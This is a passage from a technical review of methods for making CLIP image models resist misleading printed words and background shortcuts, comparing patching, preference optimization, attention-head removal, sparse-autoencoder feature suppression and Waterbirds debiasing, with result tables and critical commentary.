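- **Joint patching** trains on all the data together. For ViT-L/14, the average over patched and preserved tasks was 15.8 points above the original model's, and only 0.5 points below that of separate specialized models.
- **Sequential patching** fixes one task at a time, and each patched model becomes the starting point for the next. Each round can erase some of what earlier rounds added. For ViT-B/32, nine rounds of plain fine-tuning left the average 4.6 points below the original model's, while mixing the weights after each round left it 11 points above. The gap to specialized models still widened as tasks accumulated.
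- **Parallel patching** fine-tunes a separate copy of the original for each task and then averages the copies. It improved on the original model but did worse than the other two.

The algebra suggests why parallel patching is weak. Trying every combination of nine mixing weights would take too long, so the researchers gave all the copies the same one. If Δᵢ is the weight change that fine-tuning on task i produces, the patched model is

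θ_old + (α/9) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₉)

and since α is at most 1, each change has at most one ninth of its strength. The sum that Wang and colleagues used to combine edited image generators has no such limit. With only two tasks, an exhaustive search for separate mixing weights was possible, and it helped. For ViT-B/32 patched on handwritten digits and EuroSAT, it raised average accuracy from 78.1% to 84.3%.

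### Training on a right and a wrong answer

PAINT's training rewards the correct class without singling out the class that the misleading word names. In *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP on pairs of answers, using existing methods for training language models. Each example has an image with a misleading word, a preferred caption that names the object, and a dispreferred caption that names the word.

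Let I(x) be the image's embedding during training and I₀(x) its embedding in the original model. T(right) and T(wrong) are the embeddings of the two captions, which stay fixed. The central quantity is

h = (I(x) − I₀(x)) · (T(right) − T(wrong)) / τ

where τ is a constant that CLIP uses to scale similarities. It measures how far training has moved the image away from the wrong caption and towards the right one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

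−log σ(βh)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a setting. The pull on an image weakens as h grows, so images that have already moved far enough receive little further change. A variant called IPO instead minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², which aims for a fixed amount of movement. KTO, the third variant, marks each caption separately as desired or undesired. All three versions add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on clean images, much like the identity loss in Defense-Prefix.

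Afzali and colleagues also averaged weights from throughout training, including the original ones, and gave the most influence to those from the beginning and end. Their comparison with PAINT therefore mainly tests the training objective. In a separate experiment with training on food photographs, replacing this average with one that favours recent weights lowered accuracy on scene photographs with printed words by only 1 to 1.5 points.

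The table shows averages over eight datasets of ordinary images, the same images with wrong class names printed on them, and three collections of real photographs. The figures for the earlier methods come from Azuma and Matsui's tests.

| Method | Ordinary images | Printed class names | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.66% | 31.31% | 46.82% |
| PAINT | 56.74% | 46.31% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 57.87% | 40.58% | 64.52% |
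| Preference optimization, IPO | 55.72% | 51.14% | 67.54% |
| Preference optimization, KTO | 57.09% | 51.74% | 66.27% |

KTO beat PAINT in all three columns, but the gains are uneven. Nearly half of its 5.43-point lead on printed class names comes from EuroSAT. On the 110 photographs that Ilharco and colleagues collected, KTO scored 56.25%, slightly below PAINT's 58.18% and well below the prefix's 63.64%. All three variants' scores on this set are exact multiples of 1/96, which suggests that Afzali and colleagues tested only 96 of the 110 photographs. They also used a single random seed, so small differences between the variants may be due to chance.

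### A dial for reading

Afzali and colleagues also trained a version that leaves both encoders fixed and adds one matrix W after them, like the "forget to spell" filter. They then adjusted its strength without further training. Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect the space and Σ stretches or shrinks it along certain directions. Raising the stretching factors to a power t gives

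W_t = UΣᵗVᵀ

At t = 0 the matrix stretches nothing, and all similarities are those of the original CLIP. At t = 1 the matrix has its trained strength. Larger values exaggerate the effect, and negative values reverse it. Suppose training multiplies a direction related to text by 0.9. Both embeddings pass through the matrix, so that direction's contribution to their similarity is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81 at t = 1, by about 0.43 at t = 4, and by about 2.3 at t = −4.

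The researchers varied t from −4 to 4 on images with misleading words. As t rose, the model labeled more images by the object and fewer by the written word. Like α in PAINT, t lets a user set the strength of the change after training, but t can also go above or below the range covered in training. The filter that Materzyńska and colleagues trained discards half of the embedding's dimensions, whereas this matrix keeps them all and stays close to a pure rotation, which should preserve more detail about the objects.

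The same approach can target rules that don't involve text. Afzali and colleagues trained a matrix to favor captions with the wrong gender, such as "The woman is working" for a picture of a man, and then looked for an intermediate t at which gender no longer influenced the choice of caption. In one search for images of police, the original CLIP returned two women and eight men, and the model at the intermediate setting returned five of each, though ten results from a single search are too few to measure bias.

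### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Several recent defences avoid retraining the encoder. *Dyslexify* lists PAINT as the earlier defence that relies on fine-tuning, and presents its own method's not needing gradients as an advantage. In 2026, Liu and colleagues applied another training-free method to the CLIP encoders inside larger vision-language models. It improved those models' answers to questions about images with misleading text. Both methods require finding the parts of the encoder that process text, while PAINT and preference optimization do not.

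## Finding and switching off the parts of CLIP that read text

Unlike PAINT, several projects from 2025 and 2026 returned to the older idea of first finding where a network applies a rule. They located the parts of CLIP's vision transformers that read text and switched them off.

### When written words reach the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) started with photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class on each. For every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, the model's running summary of the image. One probe predicted the object and the other the printed word.

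The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% accuracy. This pattern held in OpenCLIP models (openly released versions of CLIP) of five sizes, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Accuracy generally rose after the attention layers and fell after the fully connected layers between them, which suggests that attention heads add information about the word.

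The probe only had to distinguish 100 words in three fonts, so its high accuracy doesn't show that the class token can represent arbitrary words. The sharp rise shows only the layer at which the information reaches the class token, and the vectors for the image patches may have encoded the letters several layers earlier.

### Choosing heads and cutting them off

For each head, the researchers measured how much of the class token's attention to the image goes to patches with text:

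score = sum over images of (attention to text patches / attention to all patches)

They computed the score on 10,000 photographs with text added in the bottom two rows of patches. A head that spread its attention evenly over the 14×14 grid would give those rows about 14% of it. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers with these heads.

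A head could also get a high score by attending to the bottom of every picture, so the researchers tested the heads by switching them off. Their program tries one head at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and keeps it off only if this raises accuracy on photographs with misleading words. The program stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

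At each layer, the heads update the class token by addition:

new class token = old class token + h₁ + h₂ + … + h_H

Here hᵢ is head i's contribution to the class token, which the program sets to zero for the selected heads. These heads still pass information between the patches. The program leaves the weights unchanged because each head uses the same weights for the class token and the patches, and zeroing them would remove its output for both.

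The search needs no gradients or training, but it needs labelled photographs to measure accuracy. For ViT-B, it took about an hour on one graphics processor, compared with four hours to train a Defense-Prefix. For ViT-L, each took about six and a half hours.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to the image patches when an image contains text. Some ordinary photographs produced the same response, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright notices. When the researchers forced the selected heads to attend less to the patches and more to the class token, misleading words had less influence, and the opposite change increased their influence.

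### Gains and losses by model size

The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the change. RTA-100 is the collection of 1,000 images with misleading labels that Azuma and Matsui used.

| Model | Heads switched off | Printed wrong class names | RTA-100 | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.94% → 66.84% | 56.30% → 68.30% | 74.36% → 75.00% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.90% → 72.22% | 54.40% → 71.00% | 79.76% → 79.52% |
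| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.08% → 75.34% | 53.10% → 68.30% | 83.74% → 83.40% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.70% → 68.76% | 50.00% → 62.00% | 83.24% → 82.58% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.90% → 78.64% | 61.00% → 72.90% | 85.06% → 84.72% |

Neither the gains nor the losses follow a clear trend with model size. The losses on ordinary photographs are small partly because the search used the same 100 classes and stopped before the loss reached one point. On photographs of food and aircraft, which the search did not use, most losses were also below one point. ViT-L was the exception, losing 1.17 points on food and 1.74 on aircraft.

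The researchers tried a simpler defence, in which a program detects text in the image and blurs it. On images with printed class names, blurring did better than switching off heads for all five models, by between 1.7 points (ViT-B) and 10.8 points (ViT-G). It changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every new image, whereas switching off heads adds no work once the search is finished. But the large gap for ViT-G suggests that the remaining heads still carry much of the word's influence in that model.

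The same procedure helped a medical version of ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one melanoma test, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy to 81.4% with the text and 84.4% without it.

### Suppressing features inside one layer

A head is a fairly coarse unit, because it may carry several kinds of information. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) worked with much narrower units in ViT-B/32. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's output x as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features:

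x ≈ b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + …

Each nⱼ is a fixed direction, fⱼ is the strength of that feature in the current image, and b is a constant. The layer's output has 768 numbers, and the autoencoder has 49,152 features. Training adjusts the directions to reproduce x accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. It requires images but no labels.

The purpose is to get features that each represent one recognizable thing, because single units often respond to several. In one test, the researchers amplified a quarter of the features in the last layer, one at a time, and checked which of 5,000 concepts this could make CLIP predict. Amplifying features made CLIP predict about 550 of the concepts, compared with about 50 for the layer's original units.

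To find the features that respond to text, the researchers compared each feature's average strength on photographs with and without a printed word. They kept those whose strength rose by more than a set amount when the word was present, then added features with similar directions to catch any the comparison had missed. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Setting their strengths to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

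The next table gives the share of correct answers on three collections of images with misleading labels.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Ilharco's 110 photographs | Materzyńska's 180 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Suppressed features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim a new best result on the 110 photographs, but their lead of 0.01 over the prefix is about one photograph. The figures are comparable only within this table. Azuma and Matsui's unprotected ViT-B/32 scored 19 points lower on RTA-100 and 13 points lower on the 110 photographs than the unprotected model here, so the two studies must have used different weights or test conditions.

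The class token is almost fully computed by the last layer, so suppressing features there resembles applying the "forget to spell" filter. It doesn't show which earlier parts of the network supplied the information about text.

### Finding the heads without labels

In a 2026 preprint on label-free localization, Liu and colleagues argue that attention shows where a head takes information from but not what it passes on. They train a separate sparse dictionary on the output of each head in the last fifth of the network, so each learned feature belongs to one head. They then score the features in two ways.

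The text attribution score measures whether text strengthens a feature. Suppose a head gives patch j a share aⱼ of its attention, and gⱼ is how strongly that patch's information points along the feature. The feature's activation is b = Σ aⱼgⱼ, and a slight increase in the attention score of patch j changes it in proportion to

aⱼ(gⱼ − b)

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a text patch with g = 1 and 40% to an object patch with g = 3. Then b is 1.8, and the result is −0.48 for the text and +0.48 for the object. The head looks like a text head if we consider only its attention, but the feature depends on the object. The score compares the positive values on text patches with those elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compute it on unlabelled images with a strip of text added to one side.

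The clarity score doesn't require added text. A feature's score is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it most. A text feature can score lower than a feature for Siamese cats because the images that activate it may have only the writing in common. The method selects heads whose features have unusually low clarity for their layer, then redirects all of the class token's attention in those heads from the patches to itself.

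The clarity score can fail because CLIP's embeddings also reflect the text in images. If many images contain the same few words, their embeddings become similar, and a text feature looks like an object feature. With five words repeated across the images, the score no longer predicted which heads in ViT-H mattered (the rank correlation fell from 0.28 to 0). It worked again when the researchers compared the images with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text.

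They ran the published code for two earlier methods on the same five models. The table gives accuracy on RTA-100.

| Model | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Clarity score | Text attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.4% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 62.9% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 63.5% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.2% | 58.1% | 59.9% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
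| ViT-bigG/14 | 60.9% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 74.7% | 75.8% |

The three ways of selecting heads do about equally well on the two smaller models, but the label-free scores lead by 6 to 10 points on the larger ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a search based on attention becomes noisier as models get deeper. The amount of data may also matter, since the original Dyslexify search used more data and reached 72.9% on ViT-bigG, which would close most of the gap for that model.

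On the two smaller photograph collections, the label-free methods and the earlier methods were probably not tested on exactly the same photographs, so comparing their results is not fair. The percentages for the label-free methods are multiples of 1/160 and 1/110, while those for the earlier methods fit 1/180 and 1/103.

Only the clarity score is fully "label-free", because the researchers set the threshold for the text attribution score using a small set of attacked images. Using the clarity score did more harm in one case, lowering ViT-bigG's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points. Switching a head off only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

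The text attribution approach may not need learned features. In the preprint's comparison, applying the gradient directly to each head predicted the head's importance at least as well as using learned features did. In another 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the learned features with random directions. Few random directions line up with text, but a head's output has far fewer dimensions than the full class token, so a manageable number of draws is enough to find one. If each draw has a 5% chance of finding such a direction, 59 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

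### Heads that respond to the look of script

To find out what the selected heads respond to, Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes and recomputed the text attribution score. The ranking of heads hardly changed from the one for real words in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.98) and changed moderately in ViT-H (0.79). The heads evidently respond more to the look of script than to readable words, so they would respond to correct labels as well as misleading ones.

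In ViT-H, strips without any script predicted poorly which heads mattered, with correlations of at most 0.18, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for strips with script. In ViT-B, a blank strip predicted the heads' importance almost as well as real words did (0.55 against 0.57), so some of the "text heads" in this smaller model may respond to anything along the edge of a picture.

The researchers say their tests don't cover several kinds of attack, including handwriting, heavily warped text, very faint text, and text designed to work through heads that remain on. However, the photograph collections do contain handwritten notes.

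The benefits were also small in larger vision-language models. These models often use the features of all the patches, which Dyslexify leaves unchanged, so Liu and colleagues set the entire output of the selected heads to zero. On the easiest set of attacked images, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.3% for Gemma 3 12B and from 74.1% to 75.8% for Qwen3-VL 8B. Accuracy stayed nearly the same for InternVL3.5 8B. In Gemma, switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers worked about as well on two of the three attacked sets.

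### The cost in reading ability

Of these projects, only *Dyslexify* measures how much reading ability the model loses. The researchers showed each model word images from the IIIT5K dataset and had it choose the word in each image from a list. The table gives accuracy before and after they switched off the heads.

| Model | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.53% → 25.03% | 29.24% → 11.37% |
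| ViT-L | 65.77% → 35.50% | 35.77% → 15.30% |
| ViT-H | 63.50% → 51.27% | 34.97% → 26.40% |
| ViT-G | 65.10% → 51.40% | 37.30% → 27.27% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.84% → 54.47% | 45.07% → 29.40% |

Switching off these parts greatly reduces reading accuracy, but the loss is not proportional to the protection. ViT-B and ViT-H gained 20 and 21 points on printed class names, yet on the shorter list ViT-B lost 30 points of reading accuracy and ViT-H only 12. A better choice of which parts to switch off might therefore protect a model with less loss of reading accuracy.

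This test doesn't show how the loss affects tasks where text is only one clue, such as recognizing a bakery partly by its sign. The small losses on ordinary photographs don't show this either, because text is rarely needed to name a dog or a plane. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

Joseph and colleagues report the loss on ImageNet but don't test reading, and Liu and colleagues leave that test to future work. Their variant that switches heads off only when needed probably won't preserve the reading of signs, because text triggers the switching.

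### Does switching a part off show that the rule was stored there?

The reasoning behind these experiments comes from neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that if damage to a brain region impairs some behaviour, researchers assume the region helps produce it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that this reasoning is harder to apply to neural networks, because small groups of units often encode several concepts, and removing one part disturbs how the others work together.

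To check whether removing any similar set of heads would have the same effect, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets for each CLIP model, from the same late layers and of the same size as the clarity score's selection. On images with misleading text, the average effect of removing random sets ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, while removing the selected heads gained 13 to 23. Removing random sets also did much more damage on ordinary photographs. The choice of heads clearly matters, though for ViT-bigG the best random set gained 12.6 points and the selected set only 12.8.

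*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show whether the same change could be made elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful. The same simple edit usually did little at 16 random heads, but when Wang and Veitch optimized the edits, random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 single heads. At 5 of them, none of which had stood out in the probes, the optimized edit was as effective as fine-tuning all the layers' output matrices.

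This result is a stronger challenge to optimized edits, such as the "iPod" edit, than to switching heads off. An optimizer can push a model towards a desired answer from many places, including places that normally play no part in it. Setting a head's contribution to zero only removes what the head was adding. If this reduces the influence of misleading words, and removing random heads usually doesn't, the selected heads probably carried some of that influence.

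The selected heads move information from the patches to the class token, but they don't necessarily store the rule that makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. Earlier layers may already have recognized the letters, and CLIP's answer also depends on how the class token compares with the text embeddings. Defense-Prefix changes that comparison without altering the image encoder. In the *Dyslexify* comparison on ViT-L, the prefix did worse than switching off heads on RTA-100 (62.20% against 71.00%) but much better on Materzyńska's photographs (82.78% against 60.56%). The models could still read some words with the selected heads switched off, so other parts must carry text as well.

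A stricter test would record the selected heads' outputs on an image with a misleading word, then insert those outputs while CLIP processes the same image without the word. If CLIP then classified the image as the object the word names, those heads would be sufficient to produce the error. But the test would not show where the network recognized the letters.

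## Backgrounds and other misleading cues that are not text

Researchers could find the heads that respond to text by printing a word on any photograph and comparing the two versions, but a meadow is harder to add or remove. Santurkar and colleagues used the repainting pipeline from their synthetic tests to alter such features and measured how much accuracy a classifier lost on each class. They found that VGG16 relies on grass to recognize croquet balls but not collies.

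### Restyling one concept at a time

The same measurements can show which concepts matter to a single class. ImageNet classifiers relied on dresses to recognize a groom, on roads for racing cars, and on people for the tench, a fish (presumably because anglers pose with their catch). Networks trained on ImageNet can also differ in how much they rely on a concept. Restyling trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30%, but VGG16's by less than 5%.

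Repainting is a causal test because the ball, the light and the camera angle stay the same, so a changed prediction must come from the repainted region. Comparing photographs of croquet balls on grass with photographs of croquet balls indoors would not isolate the background in this way. The indoor photographs might also be darker or show the ball from closer up, and any of these differences could explain a loss of accuracy.

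However, the drop in accuracy may not come from the missing grass. The pipeline replaces grass with another texture, which may itself suggest a wrong class or contain distortions the classifier has never encountered. Some results suggest this. Accuracy on "damselfly" fell 15% more when plants became floral than when they became snowy, and across concepts, graffiti and autumn colours reduced accuracy more than wood or metal. If only the loss of the original texture mattered, the choice of replacement should make little difference.

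Inaccurate outlines are another risk. One of the two segmentation networks marked a concept wherever its confidence reached just 0.15, so the repainting may have covered part of the object. A few misplaced pixels would matter more on a croquet ball than on a collie, which makes the collie an imperfect control. Averaging over several styles, as Santurkar and colleagues did, helps with odd textures but not with inaccurate outlines. Repainting the grass as a different kind of grass would be a useful control, because if accuracy still fell, the repainting itself would be the cause.

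Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, searched for misleading cues without altering any images. An object detector listed what else appeared in ImageNet photographs, and for each class and each accompanying object s they computed

accuracy on images with s − accuracy on images without s

For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the largest reported gap was for baby pacifiers, where accuracy fell by more than 60 points when there was no baby in the picture. Accuracy fell by 45 points for can openers without a can and by 18.5 points for erasers without a hand. This search covers far more cues than repainting can, but it only finds correlations, and photographs of pacifiers without babies may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

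### The Waterbirds test

Most research on repairing such rules uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. Yang and colleagues give the number of training images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
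|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

CLIP has a problem with these pictures even without training on them. Yang and colleagues measured the zero-shot accuracy of two versions:

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
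|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 44.9% | 91.6% | 59.0% |
| ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.3% | 90.2% | 55.6% | 34.0% |

The ResNet does well on matching backgrounds and badly on mismatched ones. The ViT has the additional fault of favouring "landbird" whatever the background, and it misclassifies nearly half of the waterbirds even on water. Worst-group accuracy combines the two faults, and raising the "waterbird" score on every image would improve it without making the model less dependent on backgrounds. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds for the same kind of bird measures that dependence more directly. For the ViT, the gap is 9 points for landbirds and 22 for waterbirds.

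### Describing CLIP's heads in words

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked for the parts of CLIP's vision transformers that track location. Because the layers' outputs add up in the class token, the image embedding is itself a sum:

image embedding = starting value + contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all fully connected layers

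To find out which terms matter, they replaced contributions with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, so that those terms could no longer help tell images apart. Replacing the contributions of all the fully connected layers lowered zero-shot accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and replacing those of all but the last four attention layers also made little difference. In ViT-L, this left 64 heads to study.

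Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can describe it in words. The researchers collected 3,498 short image descriptions from ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm finds the description whose embedding gives the direction in which the head's output varies most across images. It then subtracts that direction and repeats the search. For one head, the top descriptions were "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle". For another, they were about letters, and for several others, they were about places, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert". Some heads had no clear theme. Sixty descriptions per head preserved most of the information. When the researchers kept only those directions and replaced everything else with its average, ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

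To repair CLIP, the researchers read the descriptions, picked the heads that seemed to track geography or the type of place, and replaced those heads' contributions with their averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, five times, and kept the best result. The last two columns below give the gap in percentage points between matching and mismatched backgrounds, calculated from their figures.

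| Model | Worst group | Best random removal | Landbird gap | Waterbird gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% → 57.5% | 52.3% | 50.5 → 36.8 | 22.6 → −1.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% → 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.1 → 22.0 | 26.9 → 14.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% → 43.3% | 37.0% | 25.4 → 10.1 | 32.6 → 19.0 |

ViT-H's worst-group accuracy hardly improved, but its dependence on the background fell by about 15 points for landbirds and 14 for waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy remained low because, after the edit, the model recognized only 62.3% of waterbirds even on water, down from 69.8%. The averages may be partly responsible. If the images used to compute them showed more land than water, the fixed contribution would push every prediction slightly towards "landbird".

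In the random control for ViT-B, the best removal achieved more than half of the targeted improvement, so choosing heads by their descriptions added only about 5 points. In ViT-L it added 15. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads from their descriptions without using labelled birds, so the ViT-L result is good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly accurate about what the heads do.

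None of the edits removed the background's influence entirely. One reason may be that they changed only what a head adds directly to the embedding. The head's output still reaches later layers, which can pass on the same information.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports similar removals in six vision models. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, which learns from images without captions. DINO's successor, DINOv2, already scored 96.7% and rose to 97.8%, so it depended little on backgrounds to begin with. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) separates CLIP's heads that respond to the species of bird from those that respond to the background. In ViT-L, the descriptions include "Image showing prairie grouse" for the species group and "Urban park greenery" for the background group.

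### Estimating the effect of every filter

How easily people can describe a part of a model, such as a head, may not indicate how much it affects a particular prediction. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, therefore measured the effects of parts without trying to interpret them. In a ResNet-50, the parts were its 22,720 convolutional filters, each of which computes one output channel of a layer.

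For a given image, their method switches off a random 5% of the filters, records the result, and repeats this with many other random selections. The result is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Linear regression then finds the weights wᵢ that best fit

margin ≈ b + sum of wᵢ over the filters left on

A negative wᵢ means that the filter tends to lower the margin on this image, so switching it off should help.

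Switching off one filter at a time, though simpler, can miss filters that duplicate each other's effect. If two filters respond to water and either one is enough to push the prediction towards "waterbird", switching off one of them changes nothing. Suppose instead that each filter is on or off at random, with equal chances. When the first is on, the push is always present, and when it is off, the push is present half the time, so the regression assigns the first filter half of the effect. If only 5% of filters are off at a time, the estimate is smaller but still above zero. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the regression's predictions for new random selections had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions from switching off single filters. The regression used 100,000 selections per image.

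To edit a model, the user supplies some target images, on which the model should improve, and some reference images, on which it should stay the same. Each filter gets a score:

τᵢ = (average wᵢ on target images − average wᵢ on reference images) / standard error of the difference

The method then switches off the k filters with the most negative scores. It needs no further training, but someone has to choose k.

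Shah and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Switching off 210 filters, 0.9% of the total, raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. They chose the filters using only 20 training images from each of the four groups. They also edited a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces on which classifiers often confuse gender with hair colour. Switching off 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85%, though overall test accuracy fell by 5%.

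The researchers describe these gains as comparable to those from specialized training methods. *Group DRO*, a common one, trains a model to reduce the error of the group with the highest error, so it needs a background label for every training image. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 86.0% for Group DRO and 92.9% for DFR, which retrains only the last layer. The edited ResNet's accuracy is close to Group DRO's and well below DFR's, though the models and training may differ.

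The method doesn't check whether the filters it switches off respond to backgrounds. It selects them by their effect on the margin, so it could also select a filter that favours "landbird" in every picture. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test that would help here. Its model scores named concepts and then classifies the image from those scores. Zeroing the background concepts shows whether the worst groups improve, and separately removing the bird concepts shows whether accuracy drops. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits weights instead, and reports that ten corrected samples were enough to substantially reduce a ResNet-34's dependence on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

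Shah and colleagues got their cleanest result with a cue they planted themselves, a blue square added to half of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered dataset learned to treat the square as a sign of an airplane, so adding it to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, they found 25 filters (about 1%) to switch off. This raised accuracy with the square to 84% and changed accuracy without it by no more than one point. A blue square is easy to remove as a cue because it always looks the same and has nothing to do with airplanes.

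### Fine-tuning against a named cue

Yang and colleagues took the more common approach and trained CLIP on Waterbirds, updating only the final matrices that map the outputs of its two encoders to embeddings. To CLIP's usual loss they added terms that pull embeddings of the same class together and push those of different classes apart. Another term separates the combinations of bird and background. It can be applied either to the images, which requires a background label for each one, or to text descriptions, which requires only the name of the cue.

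Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 90.8%, 44.9% | 88.5%, 34.0% |
| Ordinary classifier training | 93.5%, 54.4% | 96.8%, 58.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.3%, 73.7% | 94.1%, 90.8% |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss | 81.3%, 77.1% | 97.2%, 89.7% |
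| Added terms, text version | 84.7%, 77.5% | 97.1%, 89.7% |
| Added terms, image version | 83.2%, 77.5% | 96.9%, 90.5% |

Plain fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss provides nearly all of the 23- and 32-point gains over ordinary classifier training that Yang and colleagues emphasize in their abstract, and their new terms add less than one point. Average accuracy is the same as with ordinary training for the ViT but about 9 to 10 points lower for the ResNet, although they write in the abstract that it stays the same.

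The new terms had a clearer effect on which part of the image influenced the prediction. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential regions, and scored how well those regions overlapped with the bird. In the ResNet's worst group, the score was 0.128 after plain fine-tuning and 0.499 or 0.587 with the new terms. If the maps are reliable, plain fine-tuning taught the ResNet to give the right answer more often while still relying on the wrong part of the image. For the ViT, the scores were almost equal (0.697 after plain fine-tuning, 0.711 and 0.709 with the new terms). The researchers acknowledge that Grad-CAM doesn't perfectly match what a model uses.

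They also fine-tuned the ResNet to distinguish baby pacifiers from water bottles, the class it most often confused them with. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy on pacifiers without babies was 30.8%. The text version of their loss and ordinary training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 96.2%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 26 photographs, with 8 classified correctly before fine-tuning and 25 afterwards.

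Fine-tuning raised the ViT's worst-group accuracy to about 90%, well above the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues achieved by removing heads from a similar model. However, fine-tuning used nearly 4,800 labelled bird images, while removing heads used none. Yang and colleagues also needed background labels for the validation images, because they stopped training where worst-group accuracy on those images was highest.

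The difference matters most when the training data contain no mismatched birds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests this case with a version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. Group DRO breaks down there because it has no mismatched groups to improve. Retraining the last layer fails for the same reason, according to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026). That paper instead trains CLIP and SigLIP 2 to produce similar embeddings whatever the background, and reports worst-group accuracy above 90% with no mismatched birds in the Waterbirds training set. Shah and colleagues' edit, as they ran it, would also need mismatched birds from another source, since it used examples from all four groups.

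### When the background is evidence

Ordinary photographs of objects rarely contain text that matters, but nearly all have a background, which is usually informative. Ducks, for example, spend more time on water than woodpeckers do. An edit that makes a model ignore backgrounds can therefore lower its accuracy in actual use.

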